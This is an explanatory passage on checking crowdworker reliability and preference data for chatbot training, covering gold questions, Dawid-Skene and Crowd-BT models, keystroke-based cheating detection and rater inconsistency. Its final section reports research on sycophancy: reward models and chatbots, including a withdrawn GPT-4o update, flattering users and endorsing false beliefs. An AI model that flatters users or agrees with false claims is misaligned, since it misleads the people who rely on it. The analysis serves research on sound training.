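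A determined worker can get round either check. Someone who accepts everything could reject 26% of visible suggestions at random, which would lower their matching rate to an unsuspicious 74%. But they would still keep about 74% of planted errors. Using a chatbot when the suggestion is hidden also makes a worker look more careful than they are. If the worker who accepts 50% of suggestions without checking copies a chatbot on half the hidden items, and the chatbot matches the machine 90% of the time, their estimated acceptance rate falls from 50% to 28%.

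Withholding the suggestion measures how much it influences the worker's answers overall, and planting a wrong one measures how often that influence leads to a known error. Neither check distinguishes a lazy worker from one anchored by the suggestion.

### Feeding gold answers into the Dawid-Skene model

As well as using gold questions as a pass-or-fail test, the requester can give the known answers to the Dawid-Skene model, which then has some true classes to learn from. This takes only a small change to the algorithm, which is to set the probability of each gold question's known class to 100% and keep EM from revising it. Each worker's answers to gold questions then count as definitely right or wrong in that worker's error-rate table.

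A few such anchors can settle questions that ordinary labels can't. They rule out the mirror-image solution, in which every inferred answer is reversed. They can also distinguish between the two earlier accounts of the four workers, in which workers 1 and 2 were either perfect or copying a machine that is right 80% of the time. One wrong answer to a sound gold question proves that workers 1 and 2 aren't perfect. If they are copying, the chance that they answer 20 gold questions without an error is only about 1%.

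Zverev and colleagues used anchors on their video labels. They turned each possible label into a yes/no question, such as whether a dog's bark is audible in a clip, and fixed the answers for clips with trusted labels. They calculated each worker's starting error-rate table from that worker's mistakes on those clips. In-house experts had no such record, so each expert's table started with a strong presumption of accuracy, equivalent to 50 imaginary answers.

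The model still deleted too many common labels, such as wind noise and male speech, so the researchers used a Gemini model to judge the cases where the Dawid-Skene labels differed from the majority vote. They checked Gemini's proposals and accepted all of them. The final labels had an F1 score of 0.68 against the trusted set, but that figure doesn't isolate the anchors' contribution.

There can also be too few anchors to correct a false assumption. Suppose the two accepters from the earlier example, who are each right 80% of the time, and the careful worker, who is right 90% of the time, all label the same 1,000 yes/no items, 20 of which are gold questions. Each accepter gets 16 of the gold questions right, and the careful worker gets 18. A person reading these scores would rank the careful worker first.

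EM nevertheless rates each accepter at 99.6% and the careful worker at about 74%. The accepters agree on all 980 other items, which raises their estimated accuracy, and their four known mistakes are only four answers out of 1,000. Starting EM from the accuracies measured on the gold questions doesn't help, because the estimates drift back within a few rounds. The requester could give each gold question more weight. Better still, they could combine the gold questions with a model that accounts for suggestions, such as one with a separate error-rate table for each suggested answer. Gold questions with wrong suggestions would then be the most useful.

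### Timing, pasting and keystrokes

A requester can also record how workers behave on the page, which costs little per item and doesn't require known answers. The simplest thing to record is completion time. At 240 words a minute, reading two responses of 300 words each takes two and a half minutes, so someone who chooses after five seconds can't have read both in full. But a careful worker may also choose that quickly if the first line of one response gives instructions for smuggling weapons.

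Slow work proves even less about effort. A worker can open an item, answer messages for three minutes and then pick a label. Copying two responses into a chatbot and asking it to choose also takes time, and Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users were no faster than everyone else. Hourly pay makes slowness an even weaker signal, because workers earn more by taking longer.

Typed answers leave better evidence because a web page can record the keystrokes behind them. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) analysed keystrokes from 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A program on the page flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants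 submitted answers that appeared to come from AI or another outside source, even though the studies had tried to deter this.

The suspected cheats scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a quality check would not have caught them. But their answers to related questionnaire items were less consistent. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may mean that some were using a proxy server to hide their real location. In the researchers' simulations, undetected cheating on this scale weakened observed effects by 10% and raised the number of participants a study needed by up to 30%.

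A person who reads a chatbot's answer and types it out presses the expected number of keys, so the 9% would not include them. Typing rhythm might reveal more. Kumar, a Bucknell University researcher who studies it, says the timing of key presses and releases is far harder to imitate. He also cautions that the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases alone, because keyboards and typing habits differ and false positives occur.

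A worker who pastes text may still have judged the item. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) separates people who use a language model for part of a task, such as translation or wording, from those who let an AI agent complete the whole study. Both may leave pasted text, but a worker who only had a chatbot polish the explanation has still supplied a human judgement.

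Most of this evidence is unavailable for preference comparisons, because a click produces no text, typing rhythm or keystroke count. The page can record that the worker copied the responses or switched tabs, but a worker who photographs the screen with a phone does neither. Honest workers may also switch tabs, for instance to check a fact. A requester could ask for a typed reason with every choice, but this makes each item slower and more expensive, and the worker can have the chatbot write the reason too.

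AI agents can also click through tasks. *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys*, a guide from WU Vienna, notes that an agent's pointer tends to jump straight from one target to the next. The guide advises requesters to record only how text was entered, such as by typing or pasting, and never to capture sensitive content. A program that logs every keystroke would collect text the worker typed and then deleted.

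### False accusations

A check that is usually right can still flag more honest workers than cheats, because honest workers generally outnumber cheats. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers cheat, and a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the honest workers. It flags 80 cheats and 90 honest workers, so only 47% of those flagged are cheats.

If the requester acts only when two such tests both flag a worker, and the tests make independent mistakes, 64 cheats and 9 honest workers are flagged. The share of cheats among flagged workers rises to 88%, but 36 of the 100 cheats escape. The gain is smaller if one innocent habit can make both tests flag the same worker. For example, someone who dictates their answers may have both a low keystroke count and a fast completion time.

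Published accuracy figures also need careful reading, because a check's precision falls when fewer answers involve AI. In May 2025, Prolific introduced a check that uses more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and tab-switching, to detect AI use in written answers. In the company's own tests, 98.7% of the answers it flagged involved AI (its precision), and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the answers that didn't (its false-positive rate). Both figures can be correct only if at least 31% of the test answers involved AI. With the same false-positive rate, precision would be at most 94% in a crowd where 9% of answers involve AI, and at most 63% where 1% do.

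Real crowds may be close to that last case. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that used Prolific's detection tool on responses from 13 survey companies. The tool flagged fewer than 48 of about 4,800 responses (under 1%) from twelve of the companies. If it wrongly flags 0.6% of honest responses, about 29 of those flags would be mistakes. At the thirteenth company, it flagged about 64 of 400 responses (around 16%), and only two or three of those flags would be mistakes. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence at the thirteenth company than at the other twelve.

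The people affected often have little chance to object. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes a *Business Insider* investigation of 85 documents that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Spreadsheets listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files named contractors the company had "mistakenly banned".

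The files confirm that the company made such mistakes, but a list of names can't show how often. That would require knowing how many contractors Scale had banned in total and how many of them had cheated. Some of the public documents were also editable, so an outsider could have changed what they recorded about a contractor. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

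## Reliability estimates for preference comparisons

Researchers designed most of the methods so far for labels such as "abusive" or "cat". A preference comparison, where the label is "response A is better", may have no single right answer. When two careful workers disagree, a model that assumes a right answer must count one of them as wrong.

The letters A and B usually indicate only which response was on the left. If the requester shuffles the order, each side is better about half the time, so a worker who always clicks left does no better than one who flips a coin. The requester can easily detect this habit without another worker's labels, because a careful worker should choose the left response in about 50% of shuffled pairs, with a standard deviation of only about 3.5 percentage points over 200 pairs.

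Ties are common, but many forms force a choice. When a form allows ties, annotators differ widely in how often they use them. In the aesthetic comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A high tie rate may mean that a worker is scrupulous, or that they press "tie" to avoid deciding.

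The last difficulty is that agreement-based methods need several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that very few public preference datasets have several labels per comparison, and that many leave out annotators' identities.

### Adding worker reliability to the Bradley-Terry model

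The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability *p* that A is better, and it treats all workers alike. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a reliability *r* for each worker, defined as the probability that the worker reports the true preference. In their model, Crowd-BT, the chance that a worker reports A is

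r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

The first term covers cases where A is better and the worker says so. The second covers cases where B is better and the worker reports the opposite. With *p* = 0.8:

| Reliability | Chance of reporting A | Effect of the worker's label |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 80% | Counts in full |
| r = 0.5 | 50% | None, because the chance is 50% whatever the scores are |
| r = 0 | 20% | Counts as a vote for the other response |

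Comparisons with *p* close to 0 or 1 give the most information about a worker's reliability. If *p* is 0.5, all workers report A half the time, whatever their *r*. If *p* is 0.99, a worker with *r* = 0.9 reports A 89% of the time, and one with *r* = 0.6 reports it 60%.

Crowd-BT can estimate the reliability of workers who judge different pairs, as long as the pairs are linked. If other workers have established that A beats B and B beats C, the scores predict how a worker should compare A and C. Chen and colleagues had in mind tasks such as ranking web documents, where each document appears in many comparisons, but a chatbot response often appears in only one. Crowd-BT can then fit any label perfectly by giving the chosen response a very high score, and it would rate every worker as 100% reliable. Chen and colleagues keep the scores finite by adding an imaginary opponent that wins once and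 loses once against each item, but this adds no evidence about the worker.

Like the Dawid-Skene model, this model also has a mirror-image problem, because reversing every score and replacing each *r* with 1 − *r* leaves all the predictions unchanged. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from *r* = 1 for every worker if most are good, and otherwise setting each worker's starting *r* from their results on a few gold comparisons.

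### A reward model as the second opinion

A reward model can link comparisons that have no responses in common, because it calculates scores from the text. If it has learned from thousands of other comparisons that working code beats broken code, it can supply *p* for a pair of programs that only one worker has seen. The worker's estimated reliability then depends on how often they agree with the reward model.

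Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the Crowd-BT formula in this way. They work with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using the chatbot's own probabilities for the two responses to calculate *p*. Their procedure alternates between labels and workers, as EM does:

1. For each comparison, calculate the probability *w* that the worker's label is correct. If *p* is the model's probability for the response the worker chose, then w = r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)).
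2. Train the chatbot with weight *w* on the worker's choice and 1 − *w* on the opposite choice.
3. Set each worker's reliability to the average *w* of their labels.

For a worker with *r* = 0.8, *w* is 97% if the model's probability *p* that their choice is better is 90%, and 31% if *p* is 10%. Training moves *p* towards *w*, which is higher than *p* for any worker whose reliability exceeds 50%. Training therefore still favours such a worker's choice when *w* is low, although Cao and colleagues describe it as flipping towards the opposite preference. In the second case, *p* moves from 10% towards 31%, and the push is about 23% as strong as in ordinary DPO.

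Cao and colleagues added the procedure to four training methods and applied them to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with a version of GPT-4, by up to 7.0 percentage points. They also proved that the procedure recovers workers' true reliabilities, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, in which case a requester would have little need for the workers.

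In practice the model learns preferences from the same workers it is used to assess, so the reasoning is circular. Suppose most workers favour longer responses, and the model has learned to give the longer one a 90% chance of being better. A careful worker who judges only accuracy chooses the longer response in half the pairs. Crowd-BT fits this worker's choices with 0.9 × *r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*) = 0.5, which gives a reliability *r* of 0.5, the same as for someone who clicks at random. At that value *w* equals *p*, so the careful worker's labels have no effect on training. A worker who looks only at length gets a reliability of 100%. A shared preference for agreeable answers would distort the reliability estimates in the same way.

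*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that learns a shared reward model and a trust value for each expert, which can be negative. The simulated experts compared sequences of actions and never judged the same pairs. With three reliable experts and one who consistently preferred the worse option, the method learned the right ranking in all 200 runs and correctly reversed the fourth expert's labels. With one reliable expert and three contrary ones, it learned the reversed ranking every time.

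They then tried all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, contrary and random experts. The method recovered the right ranking about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered contrary ones, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal. Experts who answered at random had much less effect on the results. These results required the reward model to start with all scores at zero. When it started with large random scores, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one contrary one, because the early trust values were higher for whichever experts happened to agree with those scores.

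### Dawid-Skene on real preference data

When several people have judged each pair, the requester can use the Dawid-Skene model itself. Huang and colleagues did this with three classes: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Their main dataset was MultiPref, the same 10,461 comparisons to which Zhang and colleagues added simulated copiers. Huang and colleagues added no simulated annotators. They used judgements of which response was more helpful to estimate error-rate tables for the 227 real annotators.

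Each annotator's score is the average of their table's diagonal, so someone who clicks at random scores 33%. The average annotator scored 64.6%, and most scored between 50% and 80%. A few scored below 40%, but most of them had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so banning the lowest scorers would mainly remove newcomers.

The score also depends heavily on how people use ties. An annotator who identifies the better response every time but never declares a tie gets 100%, 0% and 100% on the diagonal, so their average is 67%, barely above the typical annotator's.

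Huang and colleagues use the estimates twice in training. They first replace the majority vote with the Dawid-Skene answer and drop every pair whose answer is a tie. They then weight each remaining pair according to how strongly the annotators agreed, with reliable annotators' votes counting for more. With the standard settings, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair on which four equally reliable annotators split three to one gets 0.59. The weight never falls below 0.5. Because it depends only on how reliable the annotators are relative to one another, two careless annotators who agree count as much as two careful ones who agree.

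The table shows results on MultiPref for two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. SimPO and IPO are variants of DPO. Each figure is a win rate against an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length, and Arena-Hard uses harder prompts.

| Method and model | AlpacaEval 2: standard | AlpacaEval 2: with reliability | Arena-Hard: standard | Arena-Hard: with reliability |
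|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| DPO, Qwen | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| SimPO, Llama | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| SimPO, Qwen | 73.1% | 80.1% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| IPO, Llama | 42.0% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| IPO, Qwen | 54.6% | 55.8% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

Most of the gains are modest. The method improved 32 of 36 results, counting those from a second dataset and AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rates, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 were for SimPO, which performed very badly on the second dataset without the method.

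It is less clear that the gains came from knowing which annotators to trust, because the new method also trained on about 1,750 fewer pairs. The Dawid-Skene model classed 29.0% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% when every vote counted equally. Without the reliability estimates, the DPO results for Llama fell to roughly the standard level, but dropping the estimates also restored the extra pairs. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave part of the gain (45.2% on Arena-Hard). Removing the same number of pairs based on the raw split of votes would be a closer test of whether the reliability estimates for individual annotators matter.

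The same question is more pressing for the second dataset, HelpSteer2, because it doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the record as a substitute for the annotator's identity, which gave six "annotators" with scores from 47.9% to 69.9%. The six positions did show different scoring patterns. But if each position mixes judgements from several people, its score doesn't show how reliable any one of them is, and the method can improve training without identifying careless workers.

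### Correcting a single label

Some methods don't need worker identities or several workers' labels for the same comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the Crowd-BT formula but gives each comparison its own weight instead of giving each worker a single *r*. All weights start at 1, and a penalty keeps them there unless the trained model strongly contradicts the label. The weight of a contradicted label falls and can reach zero, in which case training uses the opposite preference.

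Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably a requester can detect a reversed label from that label alone. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, and the requester knows that the better response has a true *p* of 0.8, the best possible test is wrong 20% of the time, because honest people would choose the other response that often. To find every reversed label among 10,000 comparisons, the requester would need pairs with a *p* of about 0.9999.

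In their language model experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels. Their method's win rate didn't fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and it beat ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Undoing the reversals could at best have matched the clean labels, so some of the improvement must have another source, perhaps the lower weight on ambiguous pairs. Artificial reversals are also an easier test than mistakes that many workers share, because the model learns shared mistakes and gives those labels their full weight.

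### When a split vote is not a mistake

All these methods treat disagreement at least partly as error. If workers disagree because they have different values, reliability estimates can reverse the minority's votes, which is worse than ignoring them. Suppose every pair contains a detailed response and a short one, 80% of workers always prefer the detailed one, and 20% always prefer the short one. Crowd-BT fits these data best by giving the majority *r* = 1 and the minority *r* = 0. It then counts each vote for the short response as a vote for the detailed one, so a crowd divided four to one looks unanimous.

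Earlier, workers with minority views in ordinary labelling looked incompetent for a similar reason. With preference comparisons, the requester may not even be able to tell that a minority exists. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall split. A 50–50 vote could come from any of these crowds:

| What produces the 50–50 vote | Two workers disagree | One worker, asked twice, gives different answers | Workers choose "no preference" if allowed |
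|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If workers answer at random, the requester should discard their answers. If they fall into two groups with lasting preferences, the requester might train a separate chatbot for each group. If no worker prefers either response, the requester should drop or rewrite the comparison. The requester can tell these cases apart by asking the same workers twice and letting them abstain.

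Researchers can also use repeated pairs to estimate lasting differences between workers. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, these differences equal the rate at which two workers disagree minus the rate at which one worker disagrees with themselves. If two workers disagree on 40% of pairs and the typical worker contradicts themselves on 25%, lasting differences account for 15 of the 40 percentage points.

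Those differences may not reflect values. A worker who copies the same chatbot both times will look stable, and so will one who always picks the longer response. The model also assumes that a worker's second answer is a fresh judgement, which isn't true if they remember the first. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous labels for each pair. Few requesters could pay for that many labels, but they could estimate an average by pooling a few repeats across many pairs.

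Separate anonymous comparisons also can't always distinguish two opposed groups of annotators from a complete mixture of opinion. For example, in one crowd judging responses A, B and C, half the people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another crowd, all six possible rankings might be equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both crowds, but full rankings would distinguish them because only two of the six orders occur in the first.

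Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report the general result that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of annotator, but rankings of three or more responses can. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator in a broad class can reliably use pairwise data to estimate how widely preferences vary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work that recommends richer feedback, such as judgements with three options. Knowing which annotator made each comparison would also help in the example above, because everyone in the divided crowd who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while only a third of such people in the mixed crowd do.

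### Filtering out inconsistent people

A requester might keep workers whose own answers are consistent, rather than compare workers with one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of consistency in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.) They argue that people often answer without having a preference, or construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

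Their evidence comes from ratings on 100-point scales, not comparisons. They used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

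The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them, so a 15-point gap could be correct. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

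The PRISM data include 44 cases in which identical exchanges received inconsistent ratings. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as having no real preference behind them, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as failures of the rating task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These labels are partly a matter of interpretation, since the same instability counts as "no preference" when the exchange is a greeting and as a "constructed preference" when it is about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

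They then divided the PluriHarms annotators by consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Removing the same number of people at random would also change some close verdicts, so the annotators' inconsistency cannot explain the full 18.6%.

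Ghafouri and colleagues correctly argue that the one-sided shift shows inconsistency is more than symmetric noise around a common average, but careless clicking can also produce such a shift. If careful people rated the prompts 75 on average, someone who clicked random points on the scale for half of them would average 62.5, or 12.5 points lower. In that case, the filter would remove noise, and the stricter verdicts would be closer to what careful people think.

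Other evidence suggests that the filter removes people with real views. The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and varied with the wording and type of content. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the difference between annotators, so the filter doesn't seem to single out a group defined by those traits. But it could still remove a point of view. For example, someone who thinks that the harm in a borderline request depends on who is asking may waver between prompts and also give lower harm ratings on average. Dropping such people would make the data more consistent and the resulting chatbot stricter.

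The scale may add to the effect, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point gap. In the extreme case, the filter passes someone who enters 100 for every prompt without reading it, since their ratings are perfectly consistent, but rejects a thoughtful annotator who changes their mind.

The published figures don't show how much of the 13.2-point difference comes from carelessness and how much from ambivalence, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Until someone tests that, removing questions is safer than removing annotators. If most annotators contradict themselves about a greeting, the requester can drop that question and keep their other judgements.

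## Feedback that rewards agreement and flattery

Workers who sincerely prefer responses that tell users they are right can pass tests of effort and consistency. If most of the crowd shares this preference, they also pass any test based on agreement among workers. The harm depends on how common the preference is and whether the users are right.

### Whether people prefer agreeable answers

Much of the research starts from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. Each comparison *φ* was +1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression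 then gave each feature a weight *α*:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each weight measures a feature's effect when the other 22 stay the same. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points (from 50% to 56%, for instance). Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. However, GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness scores, so its mistakes could have made agreement look more or less attractive than it was.

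In a second test, Sharma and colleagues showed workers pairs of responses to 266 misconceptions. One response in each pair corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user, and the researchers had picked it as the most convincing of 4,096 drafts. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were judging a stranger's mistake, so some who chose the false answer may have been persuaded by it rather than drawn to flattery.

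The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, made more mistakes of this kind. It rated the convincing false answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the false answer higher 45% of the time.

Agreeing with a user who is right is good feedback, so a general preference for agreement doesn't prove sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. Their grader, a Gemini model, judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers, most of them at Meta, applied it to HH-RLHF and two other datasets:

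| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak. If ties count as half a win, the more agreeable response wins about 55% of the time in HH-RLHF, which is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues' largest effect would produce. The two studies measured different things, but they don't seem to disagree much about the size of the effect in that dataset. The newer study adds a dataset where the preference nearly vanishes, and it shows which claims produce the preference elsewhere. Here are the gaps, in percentage points, for four kinds of claim:

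| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual and contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people rewarded agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which is roughly what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena is a large exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. A developer who trained on all three datasets would therefore get some sycophantic feedback, concentrated in certain kinds of conversation.

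How each dataset was collected may explain part of the difference. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of an open website, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The grader matched people's judgements on about 92% of test items, and two other graders found gaps in the same direction.

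Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, labellers have good reason to favour responses that agree with the claims, but a model trained on their labels may learn that agreement is rewarded whether or not a claim is valid. They did not test this by training models on the labels.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial chatbot involved ratings from ordinary users instead of paid workers. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

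The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier the same week, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much focus on short-term feedback.

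Before release, OpenAI checked the update partly with the same kind of evidence it had used in training. It gave the update to a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage seemed good. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

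OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no figures for the individual changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. But the episode shows that, in both training and testing, a developer can mistake users' approval for evidence of quality.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A reward model with a slight bias can produce a chatbot with a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how this happens. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour either group. For each such pair, let *P* be the probability that people prefer the agreeing response. The bias statistic for the prompt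 is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, *B* equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. A pair in which people choose the agreeing response 55% of the time contributes about 0.2.

Because the statistic averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose people prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time on the tenth, where the agreeing response is absurd. The nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −3.89, so *B* is slightly negative. People prefer the agreeing response on most pairs, but the reward model still gives correcting responses a higher average score.

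Training then shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring responses while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × score)

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes. Agreement with the false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When *β* is small, this reduces to comparing the two average scores, so the sign of *B* determines the direction. When *β* is large, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can reverse the result.

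For example, suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and that all agreeing responses have one score and all correcting responses another. The table shows how often the trained model would agree if people had preferred either kind of response by 55% to 45%:

| Training pressure *β* | People slightly prefer agreement | People slightly prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
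| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |

The same preference has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs, because the model produces few agreeing responses for training to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in public reward models. They took questions from a sycophancy test, added a user's mistaken opinion to each, and had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts as the number of responses grew, and less common on the others. Because the model was instructed to endorse or correct the mistake, the 30–40% may not match the rate in normal chatbot use.

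Reinforcement learning can also enlarge a bias when the judge is an AI model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness. The difference in how often the resulting models agreed inappropriately grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. They had chosen 20 values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

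The effect on a complete chatbot is harder to predict. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common, but two became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so feedback on responses can't be its only source.

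Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than independent raters do. Someone who asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon probably believes that it is. If that person rates the answers, they may prefer the one that agrees with them because they think it is correct. An independent rater is less likely to share the mistake.

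No experiment has directly tested whether people favour agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this, since ChatGPT users rate replies to messages they wrote, and so is the strong preference among Chatbot Arena users for agreement on invalid moral claims. But the overall preference for agreement was larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, and the two datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to who wrote the messages.

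### Four sycophantic workers and one truthful one

Paying independent raters doesn't remove the problem if they share a taste for agreeable answers, and the Dawid-Skene model can then rate the most accurate worker as the least reliable. Suppose five workers judge the same pairs of responses, with the left and right positions shuffled. In 30% of the pairs, one response is agreeable but false and the other is correct but unwelcome. Four of the workers always choose the agreeable response in these pairs, and the fifth always chooses the correct one. In the other 70% of pairs, each worker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent.

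Each of the four sycophantic workers is right on 0.7 × 90% = 63% of all pairs. The truthful worker is right on that 63% plus the full 30%, or 93%. With plenty of pairs, if EM starts from the majority vote and assigns each worker a single accuracy, it rates each sycophantic worker at about 93% and the truthful worker at about 62%, almost exactly the reverse of their true accuracies.

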